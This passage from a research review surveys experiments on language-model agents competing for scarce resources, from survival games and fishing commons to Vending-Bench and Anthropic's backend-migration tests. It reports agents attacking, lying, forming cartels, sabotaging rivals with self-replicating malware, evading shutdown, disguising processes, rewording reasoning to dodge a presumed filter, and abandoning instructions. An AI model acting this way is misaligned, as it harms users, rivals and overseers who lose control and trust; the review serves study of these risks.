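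The models may also have been playing a role. Fiction has many scenes in which one starving stranger could kill another, and a model trained to continue text may produce what such a character would do. An agent with access to real tools does the same damage whether or not it is playing a role. But if role play explains the attacks, they should be rarer in settings that don't resemble a survival story, such as most work on a shared server.

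Masumori and Ikegami argue against one version of this explanation, in which GPT-4o attacked only because it treated the trial as a game. If that were so, they reason, adding a sentence that called it a game should not have reduced its attacks. But the sentence may have brought to mind fair play, or made it more obvious that someone was running a test, and a model that recognises a test may behave better. The results for the Gemini models don't settle the matter. The Pro model attacked equally often with and without the sentence. According to the paper's text, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking only under the default prompt, but the paper's table lists attacks in half of the default trials and in none of the "game" trials.

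The paper also says aggression emerged only in larger models and warns that the problem may grow as models improve. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini fit this pattern, but no other pair does. GPT-4.1 was as peaceful as its mini version, Claude Sonnet 4 was as peaceful as the smaller Haiku, and the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked as often as Pro. The differences between developers are larger than any consistent difference between sizes.

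### When thinking costs energy

Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026), in *The Energy Society*, gave their agents explicit goals and made them pay for thinking. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and here every token draws on the energy that keeps the agent running. The cost of a reply is:

C = k × T × S^α

Each reply uses kTS^α units of energy, where T is the number of tokens, S is the size of the model in billions of adjustable weights, k is 0.015 and α is 0.5. A 2,000-token reply therefore uses about 60 units for a model with 4 billion weights and about 90 for one with 9 billion. Agents earn energy by answering exam questions, worth 200, 500 or 800 units depending on difficulty, and agents that solve the same question split the reward. An agent with no energy left stops until another agent donates some.

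Five agents played for 30 simulated days. Their prompt set the goal of maximising either their own energy (the competitive version) or the group's total (the cooperative version). In the competitive version, no agent donated. The three smaller models stayed active throughout, while the two larger ones ran out of energy in every run, after 14.0 and 5.2 active days on average. In the cooperative version, one small model spent 29% of its actions donating, and nearly all donations went to the two larger models. That donor ran out of energy in two of the five runs. The two versions differ mainly in the stated goal, so comparing them shows how closely the agents followed instructions but gives little evidence of how selfish they would be without a stated goal.

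Hansen and colleagues then cut the number of questions from twelve a day to six. The three small models again stayed active for all 30 days in the competitive version, although the researchers had expected the agents to struggle. Choosing among fewer questions took less energy, which may have partly offset the effect of scarcity, since most of the agents' energy savings came from shorter decisions.

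In another variant, an agent could spend 10 units to cancel the reward for one question. Only one model did so, four times in total, all in the competitive version. Sabotage took few units but used up the agent's turn, a hidden drawback similar to that of firing in Gathering. The agents showed a milder form of selfishness in the discussion before each day's choices. Under competition, they more often advised several others to attempt the same question, which they avoided themselves.

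The researchers changed one feature at a time and never combined sabotage with a shortage of questions, so their results can't show whether scarcity would have made sabotage more common. They also used only five runs per setting and models of 4 to 9 billion weights, far smaller than the leading systems. They warn that different wording could have changed the agents' behaviour considerably.

### Raising the cost of living

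Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, varied how hard it was for agents to survive. Sixteen agents, all using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gathered food on a 9×9 grid called the Survival Arena. Each had to give up a fixed amount of food per turn, called the upkeep, or die. The supply of food stayed the same while the upkeep rose from 2 to 7. An attack damaged another agent in the same square and, as Pasichnyk describes it, brought the attacker no food.

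| Upkeep per turn | Attacks | Completed trades | Turns played |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (first run) | 76 | 11 | 60 |
| 2 (second run) | 85 | 12 | 60 |
| 4 | 63 | 12 | 60 |
| 5 | 61 | 29 | 60 |
| 6 | 39 | 16 | 58 |
| 7 | 19 | 8 | 20 |

Agents made fewer attacks per game at high upkeep, largely because many died early. Pasichnyk counts 648 actions in a game at the lowest upkeep, of which about 12 or 13% were attacks, and 201 at the highest, of which about 9% were attacks. Measured as a share of actions, which is closer to how Leibo and colleagues measured aggressiveness, attacks fell only slightly under pressure, whereas aggression rose with scarcity in Gathering.

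Pasichnyk emphasises that trades peaked at an upkeep of 5, and compares this to the Yerkes-Dodson law in psychology, which holds that performance is best under moderate stress. The peak comes from a single game. The two games at the lowest upkeep gave similar results, but they don't show how much results would vary at 5. In another game, agents had to compete for mates rather than to survive, and none attacked. That game also had a smaller grid, new actions and fewer turns, so the cause is uncertain.

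Claude 3.5 Sonnet attacked regularly in this arena, whereas the two Claude models in Masumori and Ikegami's trials never did. These were different models, so the results don't contradict each other, but they are a reason not to call any developer's models peaceful on the basis of one game. Agents in the arena also have scores for strength, speed, charisma and three other traits, much like characters in a fantasy role-playing game. This framing may make models more likely to attack than a plain account of two agents short of energy would. Nobody has tested this by running the same rules under another description.

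The rules of a simulated world can also produce much of the overall pattern by themselves. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents that followed simple fixed rules could match the general trend in resources and the attack rates seen with language-model agents, but they could not reproduce how the language models' behaviour changed from one prompt to another. The match is partly due to selection, because the comparison used the 1% of rule-based simulations that fitted best. Still, it suggests that an attack rate alone is weak evidence of what the language model contributes.

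### Five agents and a lake

Unlike the commons game, none of these worlds lets agents destroy the resource permanently. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the best-known test for language models where this can happen. In its fishing version, five copies of one model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, then see each other's catches and talk. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses. Otherwise, the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons.

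Five agents can each take 10 tons of fish a month indefinitely. If each takes 12, only 40 tons remain, which double to 80. A second catch of 12 each leaves 20, which double to 40. In the third month, the same catch would require 60 tons, more than the lake holds, so the agents empty it.

Piatti and colleagues also tested versions with sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, and ran each of the three scenarios five times for up to twelve simulated months. GPT-4o did best, preserving the resource in eight of its fifteen runs (53.3%), followed by Claude 3 Opus with seven (46.7%). Eight of the thirteen models in the main results never succeeded, and several emptied the lake in the first month.

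GPT-4o was the most careful fisher in GovSim but the most frequent killer in Masumori and Ikegami's trials. In GovSim, agents could talk to each other and had reason to preserve a renewable stock for future harvests, while in the starvation trial there was nothing to preserve. A "cooperativeness" score that ignored these differences would be close to meaningless.

Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to agents' inability to work out the long-term effects of overfishing. As evidence, they report that survival improved significantly when agents were asked to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they do, a method they call universalization. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), the prompt tells agents that the resource will shrink next month if everyone takes more than a stated amount, which is the exact sustainable limit. The prompt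 therefore gives agents the result of a calculation as well as a moral idea, and either could explain the improvement. Under either explanation, overfishing counts as defection even if the agents meant to preserve the lake.

A selfish agent can exploit a cooperative group. When Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer told to care only about its own profit to a group of four fishing agents, GPT-4o's survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and catches became much less equal. In some runs, the original four persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

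Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran the lake simulation with newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, and made it possible for agents to starve. The five agents each need 7 units of fish a round, or 35 in total, and a full lake yields 50. In the harshest version, the lake shrinks until it yields only 28, and the group can't feed everyone from fishing alone. Without any power to make laws, groups got through all twelve rounds with no one starving in 52.5% of runs when fish were plentiful, and in none in the harshest version. The second result is mostly due to the shortage itself, since an agent that took only the 7 units it needed would already exceed its equal share of 5.6.

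Rehm's agents could also write laws as short programs and vote on them. This raised the success rate to 75% in the plentiful lake but only to 2.5% in the fatal one. Agents often drafted laws that would expel a member, which would have reduced the demand for fish. When the ballot showed who would be expelled, only 1.6% of those laws passed. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own proposals 85% of the time when they would expel another agent, but 3% of the time when they would expel Qwen itself.

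When Rehm gave groups in the fatal version a shared reserve of 100 units, proposals to expel members almost disappeared, and 10 of 40 groups kept all five members to the end. This comparison is better evidence than the starvation trial that scarcity drives conflict, because the two conditions differed only in the reserve.

Prompt wording mattered just as much. Rehm fixed one law, one situation and one voting form, and varied a short note at the end of the prompt. One sentence could move the share of agents that approved their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. Five of the notes produced approval rates within 9 percentage points of each other under abundance, but almost 90 points apart under fatal scarcity. Scarcity itself made agents far more sensitive to wording in this experiment, so researchers can't treat wording as noise and average it away.

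### Free-riding by reasoning models

Some language models write out long reasoning before they answer. Better planning might help them protect a common resource, but it might also help them see that others will make the sacrifices needed to protect it. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined this with a public-goods game, in which agents pay into a shared project instead of taking from a shared stock.

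Seven agents each receive 20 points per round and choose how many to contribute. The game multiplies the contributions by 1.6 and divides the result equally. If all seven contribute everything, each ends with 32 points. An agent that keeps its 20 points while the other six contribute everything ends with 20 + 1.6 × 120/7, or about 47. If nobody contributes, everyone stays at 20. In each of the 15 rounds, agents can also choose between a group that lets members reward and punish each other and one that doesn't.

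Piedrahita and colleagues counted an agent as a free rider in any round where it gave 5 points or fewer. The four conventional models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, had no free riders. Among OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-mini free-rode in 69% of cases and o1-preview in 51%. Llama contributed 18.7 points on average, slightly more than the 18.3 average in the human experiment on which the researchers based the game. The people relied mainly on punishment, however, while the models relied mainly on rewards.

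The comparison between the two groups of models doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in size, developer and training. A third reasoning model, o3-mini, allows a closer comparison because users can set how much it reasons. Its average contribution rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 points to 11.1 and then 12.6. The share of free riders went from 7% to zero and then to 30%, so at the highest setting the agents were divided between generous and selfish ones. The highest setting and o1-preview were each run only once.

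The prompt also begins by telling the agent that it is in a public goods game. Economics textbooks use the same name, and their standard answer for a self-interested player is to contribute nothing. Agents whose cooperation declined were more likely to cite this kind of analysis, so they may have treated the prompt as an exam question. Piedrahita and colleagues tried a narrative version of the prompt on Llama and o1-mini and found broadly the same behaviour. This weakens the objection but does not remove it, because a capable model may recognise a familiar problem in a new story.

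More recent evidence suggests that reasoning isn't always bad for groups. In Rehm's simulations of fatal scarcity, extended reasoning raised the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%. However, all eleven successful groups survived by expelling members, so the group benefited at those members' expense.

### Simulated societies and human ones

Researchers sometimes use such simulations to predict how people would behave, because language models have absorbed so much human writing. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Bias Cascade* with 30 classic social experiments. They first asked each model to predict the direction of the human result, for example whether a penalty raises or lowers cooperation. They then had the model play all the participants, changed the same factor and checked whether the simulated group moved in the same direction.

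The score is the share of results in the right direction minus the share in the wrong one, so guessing would give about 0. The best of eight models, GLM-5.3, scored 0.847 when predicting and 0.453 when simulating. In the simulations, it got the direction right 66% of the time and wrong 21% of the time. All eight models predicted better than they simulated. Giving GLM-5.3 its own prediction before the simulation improved its score only slightly, and the improvement could be due to chance.

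The paper gives an example of how a model can understand people and still fail to behave like them. Suppose a quarter of people believe that cooperating benefits them in one condition, and three quarters believe it in another. If people cooperate only when they believe this, cooperation rises by 50 percentage points. A model may hold the same beliefs but cooperate regardless, because its developers trained it to be helpful. Its cooperation rate is then 100% in both conditions, so the simulation shows no effect. Interaction can add further errors, because each agent responds to what the others did. Zheng and colleagues found that simulations did worse when more steps lay between the change in conditions and the outcome. This is consistent with errors building up, though they could not observe the intermediate steps directly.

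Their benchmark takes the direction of each effect from a single published study, which may be unreliable, but there are other reasons for caution. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) cites SimBench, which compared language models with twenty sets of human data and found only modest agreement even for the strongest models. Language-model simulations of starvation are therefore a poor guide to how people behave in a famine.

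The agents' resemblance to people matters less for alignment, which is concerned with what AI agents themselves will do. But Zheng and colleagues also reworded the shared instruction that assigns agents their roles, keeping the meaning roughly the same, and GLM-5.3's score ranged from 0.220 to 0.593 across the versions. The direction of a simulated effect can thus depend on phrasing that the experimenter considers unimportant. None of the attack rates from the starvation trial or the Survival Arena comes with a comparable range across wordings.

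## Language models trained by reward in competitive games

The simulations of scarcity mostly left the language models' weights unchanged, so reward did not teach the models to attack or overfish. The small networks of 2017 did learn from reward. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, by Dereck Piche, Mohammed Muqeeth and colleagues, applied this kind of training to language models. The method was naive multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains the agents as independent learners. The outcome was hard to predict, because a language model starts with habits of fairness and helpfulness that the small networks lacked.

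### Three games for two players

Each game lasts ten rounds. One is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player scores 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector scores 5 and the other player scores 0. The prompt labels the choices A and B and never names the game, which makes it harder for a model to recall the textbook answer.

In Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each player values each kind of item at either 1 or 10 apiece. Both players see all the values, and they value at least one kind differently.

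In Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends one message, then both claim a number of coins at the same time. Both players see the hands and claims before the next round, so they can respond to a lie or a greedy claim.

If the players claim p₁ and p₂ of the ten coins, player 1 receives:

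10 × p₁ / max(10, p₁ + p₂)

Claims that add up to ten or less are met in full, and larger ones shrink in proportion. Suppose Alice has rock and Bob has scissors, so Alice values the coins more:

| Alice claims | Bob claims | Coins (Alice, Bob) | Alice's points | Bob's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10, 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 5, 5 | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| 5 | 10 | 3.3, 6.7 | 33.3 | 6.7 | 40 |

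When Bob claims everything, he gains 5 points and Alice loses 50. Each player expects to hold the winning hand half the time, so two players who always leave the coins to whoever values them more average 50 points each per round, while two who always claim everything average 27.5. If a greedy player meets a cooperative one, the greedy player averages 52.5 and the cooperative one 25. These payoffs (R = 50, P = 27.5, T = 52.5 and S = 25) meet every condition for a Prisoner's Dilemma. The temptation to defect is small, since defecting gains a player only 2.5 points per round, but mutual defection leaves each player 22.5 points worse off than mutual cooperation.

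### How the training works

Piche and colleagues adapted group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training language models by reward. The procedure is as follows:

1. Freeze a pretrained model and attach low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. Training changes only the adapters.
2. Let the model play against itself in groups of games. All games in a group share the same random events, such as the hands dealt, so any difference in score comes from what the agents wrote.
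3. For each agent and round, add up the agent's rewards from that round to the end, discounting later ones. Subtract the average of the same sum in the group's other games. The difference is the agent's advantage.
4. Make the text the agent wrote in that round more likely if the advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative.
5. Repeat with the updated model.

Suppose an agent goes on to earn 300 points in one game of a group, and 250, 250 and 220 in the other three. The other three average 240, so its advantage in the best game is 300 − 240 = 60, and training reinforces what it wrote in that game. As in Q-learning, the rule has no term for fairness or the other player's score.

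### The drift towards greed

Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all learned to play greedily in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every model began with more than the greedy payoff and fell to it during training. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly scored higher than greedy play before falling back to it, while Llama and Gemma started with low scores and moved directly to greedy play. Agents in Split No-Comm learned to claim the maximum of every item, even those the other player valued more.

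In Trust-and-Split, the agents told each other the truth about their hands and then claimed all the coins, so a safety test that checked only their messages would have missed the problem. Telling the truth didn't put them at a disadvantage, because a player who is going to claim everything anyway doesn't need the information.

The most informative comparison changes only the reward. When Piche and colleagues trained the same Qwen model in Trust-and-Split on the sum of both players' rewards, pairs of the resulting agents averaged 49.9 points per round, almost the maximum of 50. When each agent was trained on its own reward, they averaged 27.5. This is good evidence that selfish reward pushes language models towards defection in these games, as it did with small networks. The language models' earlier training on human text and polite behaviour did not prevent it.

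The researchers report no difference in training when the number of rounds was random instead of fixed, although a known last round could encourage defection because nobody can punish a player afterwards. The main finding from Gathering was that scarcity made agents more aggressive. This experiment does not test whether the same is true of trained language models, because the researchers did not vary the number of coins.

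### Learning to cheat a trusting opponent

The researchers next trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open-weight model from OpenAI that they kept fixed. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to earn more at the larger one's expense, and the gap kept growing.

Some of the trained agent's gains came from lying about the rules. When GPT-OSS-120B held rock and the agent held scissors, the agent would say that scissors beat rock, that the coins were therefore worth more to it, and that its opponent should claim less. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims and used its reasoning for arithmetic instead of checking them. If it gave up all ten coins in such a round, it would lose 50 points and the agent would gain 5.

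The same training method had produced truthful messages in self-play, where the opponent claimed everything regardless of the messages it received. Lies appeared when messages could persuade the opponent to give up its coins. Whether an agent learns to deceive can therefore depend on which agents it trains with.

A run against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, gave a similar result after about 150 steps, but the researchers could afford only one run. Both opponents used low reasoning effort and might have detected the lies with more.

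### Rewarding reciprocity

Opponent shaping is one possible remedy, but the computing cost of LOLA, its best-known form, rises with the square of the number of weights, which makes it impractical for language models. Piche and colleagues therefore adapted a cheaper method called Advantage Alignment. It replaces the agent's advantage in round t with:

Aₜ + βγ × Bₜ × (γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + …)

A is the agent's own advantage, B is the other player's, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the added term. The bracket is positive if the agent has recently done better than usual and negative if it has done worse. B is positive if the current round favours the other player. The sign of the added term depends on both:

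| The agent's recent results | Effect on the other player | Added term | What training encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| good (+) | helps (+) | + | returning favours |
| good (+) | harms (−) | − | not turning on a good partner |
| bad (−) | helps (+) | − | not rewarding mistreatment |
| bad (−) | harms (−) | + | retaliating |

Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.9 and the agent's only previous advantage was −1, because the other player had been greedy. The agent now retaliates, which has an advantage of −0.5 for itself and −2 for the other player. The added term is 0.9 × (−2) × (−0.9) = 1.62, so the total is 1.12 and training reinforces the retaliation even though the agent's own advantage is negative. An opponent that learns from experience then finds that greed brings it less reward.

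The product of two negatives is positive, so when β was too large, agents could also increase the added term by doing badly themselves. The researchers therefore used the smallest β that reliably moved training away from greedy play.

They also had each agent play about half its games against older versions of itself. They trained eight Qwen agents this way in each game, changing only the random seed. In Trust-and-Split, the average scores per round were:

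| Pairing | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator (trained on summed rewards) with greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Cooperator with cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment with cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Advantage Alignment recovered an average of about 63% of the gap between greedy and fully cooperative play (14.1 of 22.4 points) and lost little to greedy opponents. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, so if those two scored 27.5, the other six averaged about 46. The agents also exploited unconditional cooperators, so they were only partly reciprocal.

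In Split No-Comm, pairs of these agents averaged 109.8 points, compared with 82.5 for greedy pairs. Without the added term, all three further training runs in each game produced greedy agents, even though the agents still played against older versions of themselves. Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

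The researchers then repeated the test that GPT-OSS-120B had failed. They froze the Advantage Alignment agents and trained new selfish agents against them. The new agents found no way to exploit the frozen ones and learned to cooperate. This is a harder test than playing against fixed strategies, but it used only one kind of learner, so it does not rule out a cleverer attack.

### How far the remedy reaches

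Advantage Alignment worked only for the Qwen 2.5 family. With the same settings, another open-weight model, Olmo 3, produced garbled output in all three runs, though tuning might have prevented this. The models were small, with 4 to 8 billion weights, and each game had two players and ten rounds. In a larger group, an agent can't easily retaliate against one player without harming the others.

Training also requires the other agent's advantages, which depend on its rewards. A developer that simulates both agents can compute these advantages, but it doesn't know the rewards of a rival company's agents. The trained agent doesn't need this information to act, so how well the remedy works depends on how closely the simulated opponents resemble the ones it later meets.

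Two agents can also cooperate at someone else's expense. In *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026) add penalties to an agent's payoff for being exploitable, colluding and harming outsiders. They tested two models with about 4 billion weights in five games and report safer behaviour than the original models in four of the games.

It is unclear how much of this comes from the penalties. GRPO compares each game's reward with the average for its group, so a penalty applied equally to every game lowers the average by the same amount and has no effect. Arumugam and colleagues note this and say they calculate the exploitability penalty separately for each game. But their printed algorithm subtracts one shared penalty from all of them, which would cancel out.

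### A year of selling snacks

Collusion and exploitation have both appeared in a business simulation with much more capable models. In Vending-Bench, built by the testing company Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the model manages stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of them adversarial. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. *Andon Labs*, an online digest of one of Anthropic's system cards, quotes a prompt that tells the agents they are competing and threatens the less profitable ones with shutdown.

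The models do not train in the Arena, but some have had relevant training beforehand. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson writes that Claude models in the Arena lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. He adds that these behaviours disappeared when Anthropic removed certain training from Claude Opus 4.8.

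Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 explains that the previous model, Opus 4.7, was trained in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, and that this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Anthropic therefore left it out for Opus 4.8, which did not show the same misconduct in Vending-Bench. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model still joined cartels, though less often than earlier models, but found no cases of the deceptive or power-seeking behaviour seen before.

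With this improvement, Opus 4.8 also fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals, much as the unconditional cooperators in Trust-and-Split lost to greedy agents. Anthropic is trying to restore the business skills without bringing back the misconduct.

If Anthropic is right about the cause, the Vending-Bench results are stronger evidence about real systems than the coin game is, because reward training would have changed how a commercial model behaved in a contest it was not trained on. Piche and colleagues tested their agents in the games they had trained on. But Opus 4.7 and 4.8 may differ in other ways, and Anthropic's account of the results includes no comparison of versions that differ only in this training.

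The model may also have behaved better because it suspected a test. Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) described the model as "scared of getting caught". Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 could readily tell simulated tests from real use, but suppressing the model's internal signs of this awareness changed its behaviour only modestly.

The misconduct soon returned in a later model, Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model lied to a supplier about a competing quote and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock. In an Arena contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to propose fixing prices. NeuronFeed reports that in other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to form cartels, chance would produce a gap at least this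 large about 10% of the time. NeuronFeed also reports that Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical "even in a simulation", then pursued it, calling it market stabilisation.

Other developers' models break deals too. In an Arena round in July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). TechFeed reports that Sol finished with about $7,400, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. A model that undercuts a cartel defects against the other sellers, but customers pay less, so the number of broken promises is a poor measure of harm.

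Misconduct is not necessary for success, either. Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*, a summary of that company's posts, says that GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena without deception. Opus 4.8's losses therefore show only that Anthropic's change reduced both misconduct and business skill, not that honesty and business skill are incompatible.

### Programs that play Gathering

Reward can also guide a language model without changing its weights. Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write programs to play Gathering and Cleanup. Ten agents ran the same program, and the model revised its code three times, each time after receiving the results. Gallego instructed the model to maximise the average reward per agent. In some runs the results included only that average, and in others they also included the measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability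 and peace from the commons game.

In Gathering, the extra measures barely changed the harvest. Gemini's programs collected about 4.6 apples per step with or without them. But with the extra measures, the models wrote programs that divided the map into territories and never fired, while with the average alone they wrote elaborate combat routines that wasted moves.

The extra measures helped more in Cleanup, where Gemini's efficiency rose from 1.79 to 2.75. Gallego explains that too few cleaners and too many can produce the same average reward, so the average doesn't show which mistake to correct. Low sustainability indicates too few cleaners, while low equality indicates too many, because cleaners earn less than the agents collecting apples.

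When Gallego prompted a model to look for loopholes, some of its programs exploited the environment instead of playing the game. He found no sign of this in the main runs.

The peaceful programs are weak evidence that capable models would avoid conflict when they compete. All ten agents shared one program, and the model's objective was to raise their average reward, so letting one agent rob another brought no benefit. This set-up resembles the training on summed rewards that produced cooperators in Trust-and-Split. Recreating the conflict of interest in the 2017 experiment would require a separate model to write each agent's program, with the objective of maximising only that agent's reward.

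## Conflict between AI agents on shared computers and networks

The Claude agents in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) interfered with each other, unlike Gallego's ten agents, which shared one objective. The Claude agents competed for a program that only one of them could control, for places in a queue and for customers.

### Three agents and one backend

In the main test, three copies of the same Claude model each had a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) and Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. A fourth virtual machine held a backend, the part of an application that runs on a server, written in Python. The agents had to migrate this backend, each to a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. At first, none of the agents knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

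An agent in this position might deploy its Rust version and later find the server running TypeScript. The cause could be a fault, an intruder or a colleague with different instructions. Anthropic reports that every model it tested soon assumed the other agents were obstructing it on purpose, and began to sabotage their work while protecting its own. Agents locked each other out of the server and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' programs. They disguised their own software as something harmless or as another agent's work, and the sabotage grew to include malware that copied itself.

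Some agents hesitated to cut off the other accounts. One, using Claude Mythos Preview, noted that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed the harm against an endless contest that would make the system unusable.

Anthropic counted a conflict as settled if it ended in one of three ways:

- Force: an agent locked the others out.
- Passivity: all but one of the agents refused to continue.
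- Truce: all the agents agreed to a settlement, by standing down or in some other way.

Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes. It is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with some safeguards lifted for vetted partners. Most episodes with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

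The 98% figure describes only how episodes ended. In some episodes with the Mythos models, one agent won by force, then undid its lockout of the others, and a truce followed. Anthropic says that models of this class often lock the others out before resolving a conflict productively, and warns that more capable models can take forceful action faster. It doesn't report how many episodes were free of sabotage. If the backend had been serving customers, even a lockout that the agents later reversed could have caused harm.

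In many of the episodes that ended in a truce, the agents left written apologies, removed their malicious code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to step in. One agent using Opus 4.8 wrote that it had "behaved badly" and that its peers had acted with integrity.

Anthropic suspects that the models differ in how consistently they consider what other agents want and how they will react. In its view, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 kept escalating because they repeatedly failed to do this. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from the same episodes it is meant to explain. A separate test, for example of how well each model predicts another agent's next move, would show whether models that are better at this also make peace more often.

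### Orders that cannot all be carried out

The agents in the migration test were fighting over control of the backend. It could run in only one of the three languages, so extra memory or processing power would not have helped. In Gathering, by contrast, players gain nothing from attacking once there are enough apples for both. The choice of language could not be divided, which is one of the obstacles to a bargain that Fearon considered. But whoever gave the orders could have ended the dispute with one message, and a message could not have done that if the agents had been short of resources. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether scarcity makes agents more aggressive.

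In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute with a tournament, comparing how well the application performed in each language. This resembles using a lottery to allocate an indivisible prize, as in bargaining theory, although a lottery is harder to rig. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust, and in its private reasoning it warned itself not to be caught "metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost and gave up the codebase.

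The agents ended the fight with a tournament they had set up themselves, but because of it, two of the three abandoned their instructions. In the terms of Sourbut and colleagues, the agents solved a cooperation problem in a way that created a control problem. A user might well prefer this to a malware fight, but would probably want to be consulted first. Anthropic similarly worries that giving agents more autonomy makes them harder to oversee and correct.

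### An accidental turf war

The migration test was inspired by behaviour that Anthropic saw in real deployment but does not describe. In its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published two months earlier, Anthropic describes a similar but unplanned conflict. It found the case while monitoring its internal traffic, which includes both ordinary use and evaluations, and doesn't say which of the two this was.

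Several Mythos 5 agents were solving maths problems. A faulty set-up sometimes started them in the same directory, where they shared files, tools and a limit on requests to an online service. Many of the agents shut down others that shared these resources and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Some gave their programs misleading names or launched decoys. Some also changed the words they used in their reasoning, because they wrongly believed that a filter was scanning it for keywords and stopping them.

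This case looks more like competition over a scarce resource than the migration test does. The agents' tasks didn't conflict, but they drew on the same limited supply of requests, so each agent that stopped left more for the rest. However, nobody tested whether a higher limit made the agents less aggressive. They may have been reacting to interference with their files, or to being shut down. The case shows that agents with compatible tasks can obstruct each other, but not that a shortage made them do so.

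The same model, Mythos 5, reached a truce in 98% of the migration episodes. The difference may arise because an agent can't negotiate with a rival it doesn't know about. If it blames a filter for its interrupted work, it will try to evade the filter. In the migration test, the agents had four hours to work out who was undoing their changes, and could leave each other messages in the shared code. Mythos 5's high truce rate may therefore depend on the setting as much as on the model.

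Anthropic's game-building test gives some support to this explanation. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game together. They had a shared forum and knew about each other from the start. They coordinated badly in many runs, but Anthropic mentions no sabotage. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) and Opus 4.6 opened 980. Few made it into the game. The requests often conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them.

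Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. This is a little like the commons game, in which an armed agent avoided overharvesting by keeping a territory to itself. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high acceptance rate with substantial work on shared files. The game-building agents both knew about each other and had a common goal, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

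### When copies make the same choice

Copies of a model with similar prompts and tools tend to act alike, even when they have many options. In an early version of the game-building test, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their code branches the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop where Anthropic gave no guidance on subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

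Unlike a shared preference for a title, a shared preference for a server may cause harm. Suppose ten agents each have one job to run on either of two servers, and each server can handle five jobs a minute. If reasoning leads all ten agents to choose the first server, only five jobs run in the first minute. If each agent chooses a server by flipping a coin, about 8.8 jobs run in that minute on average. If the agents agree to split evenly, all ten do.

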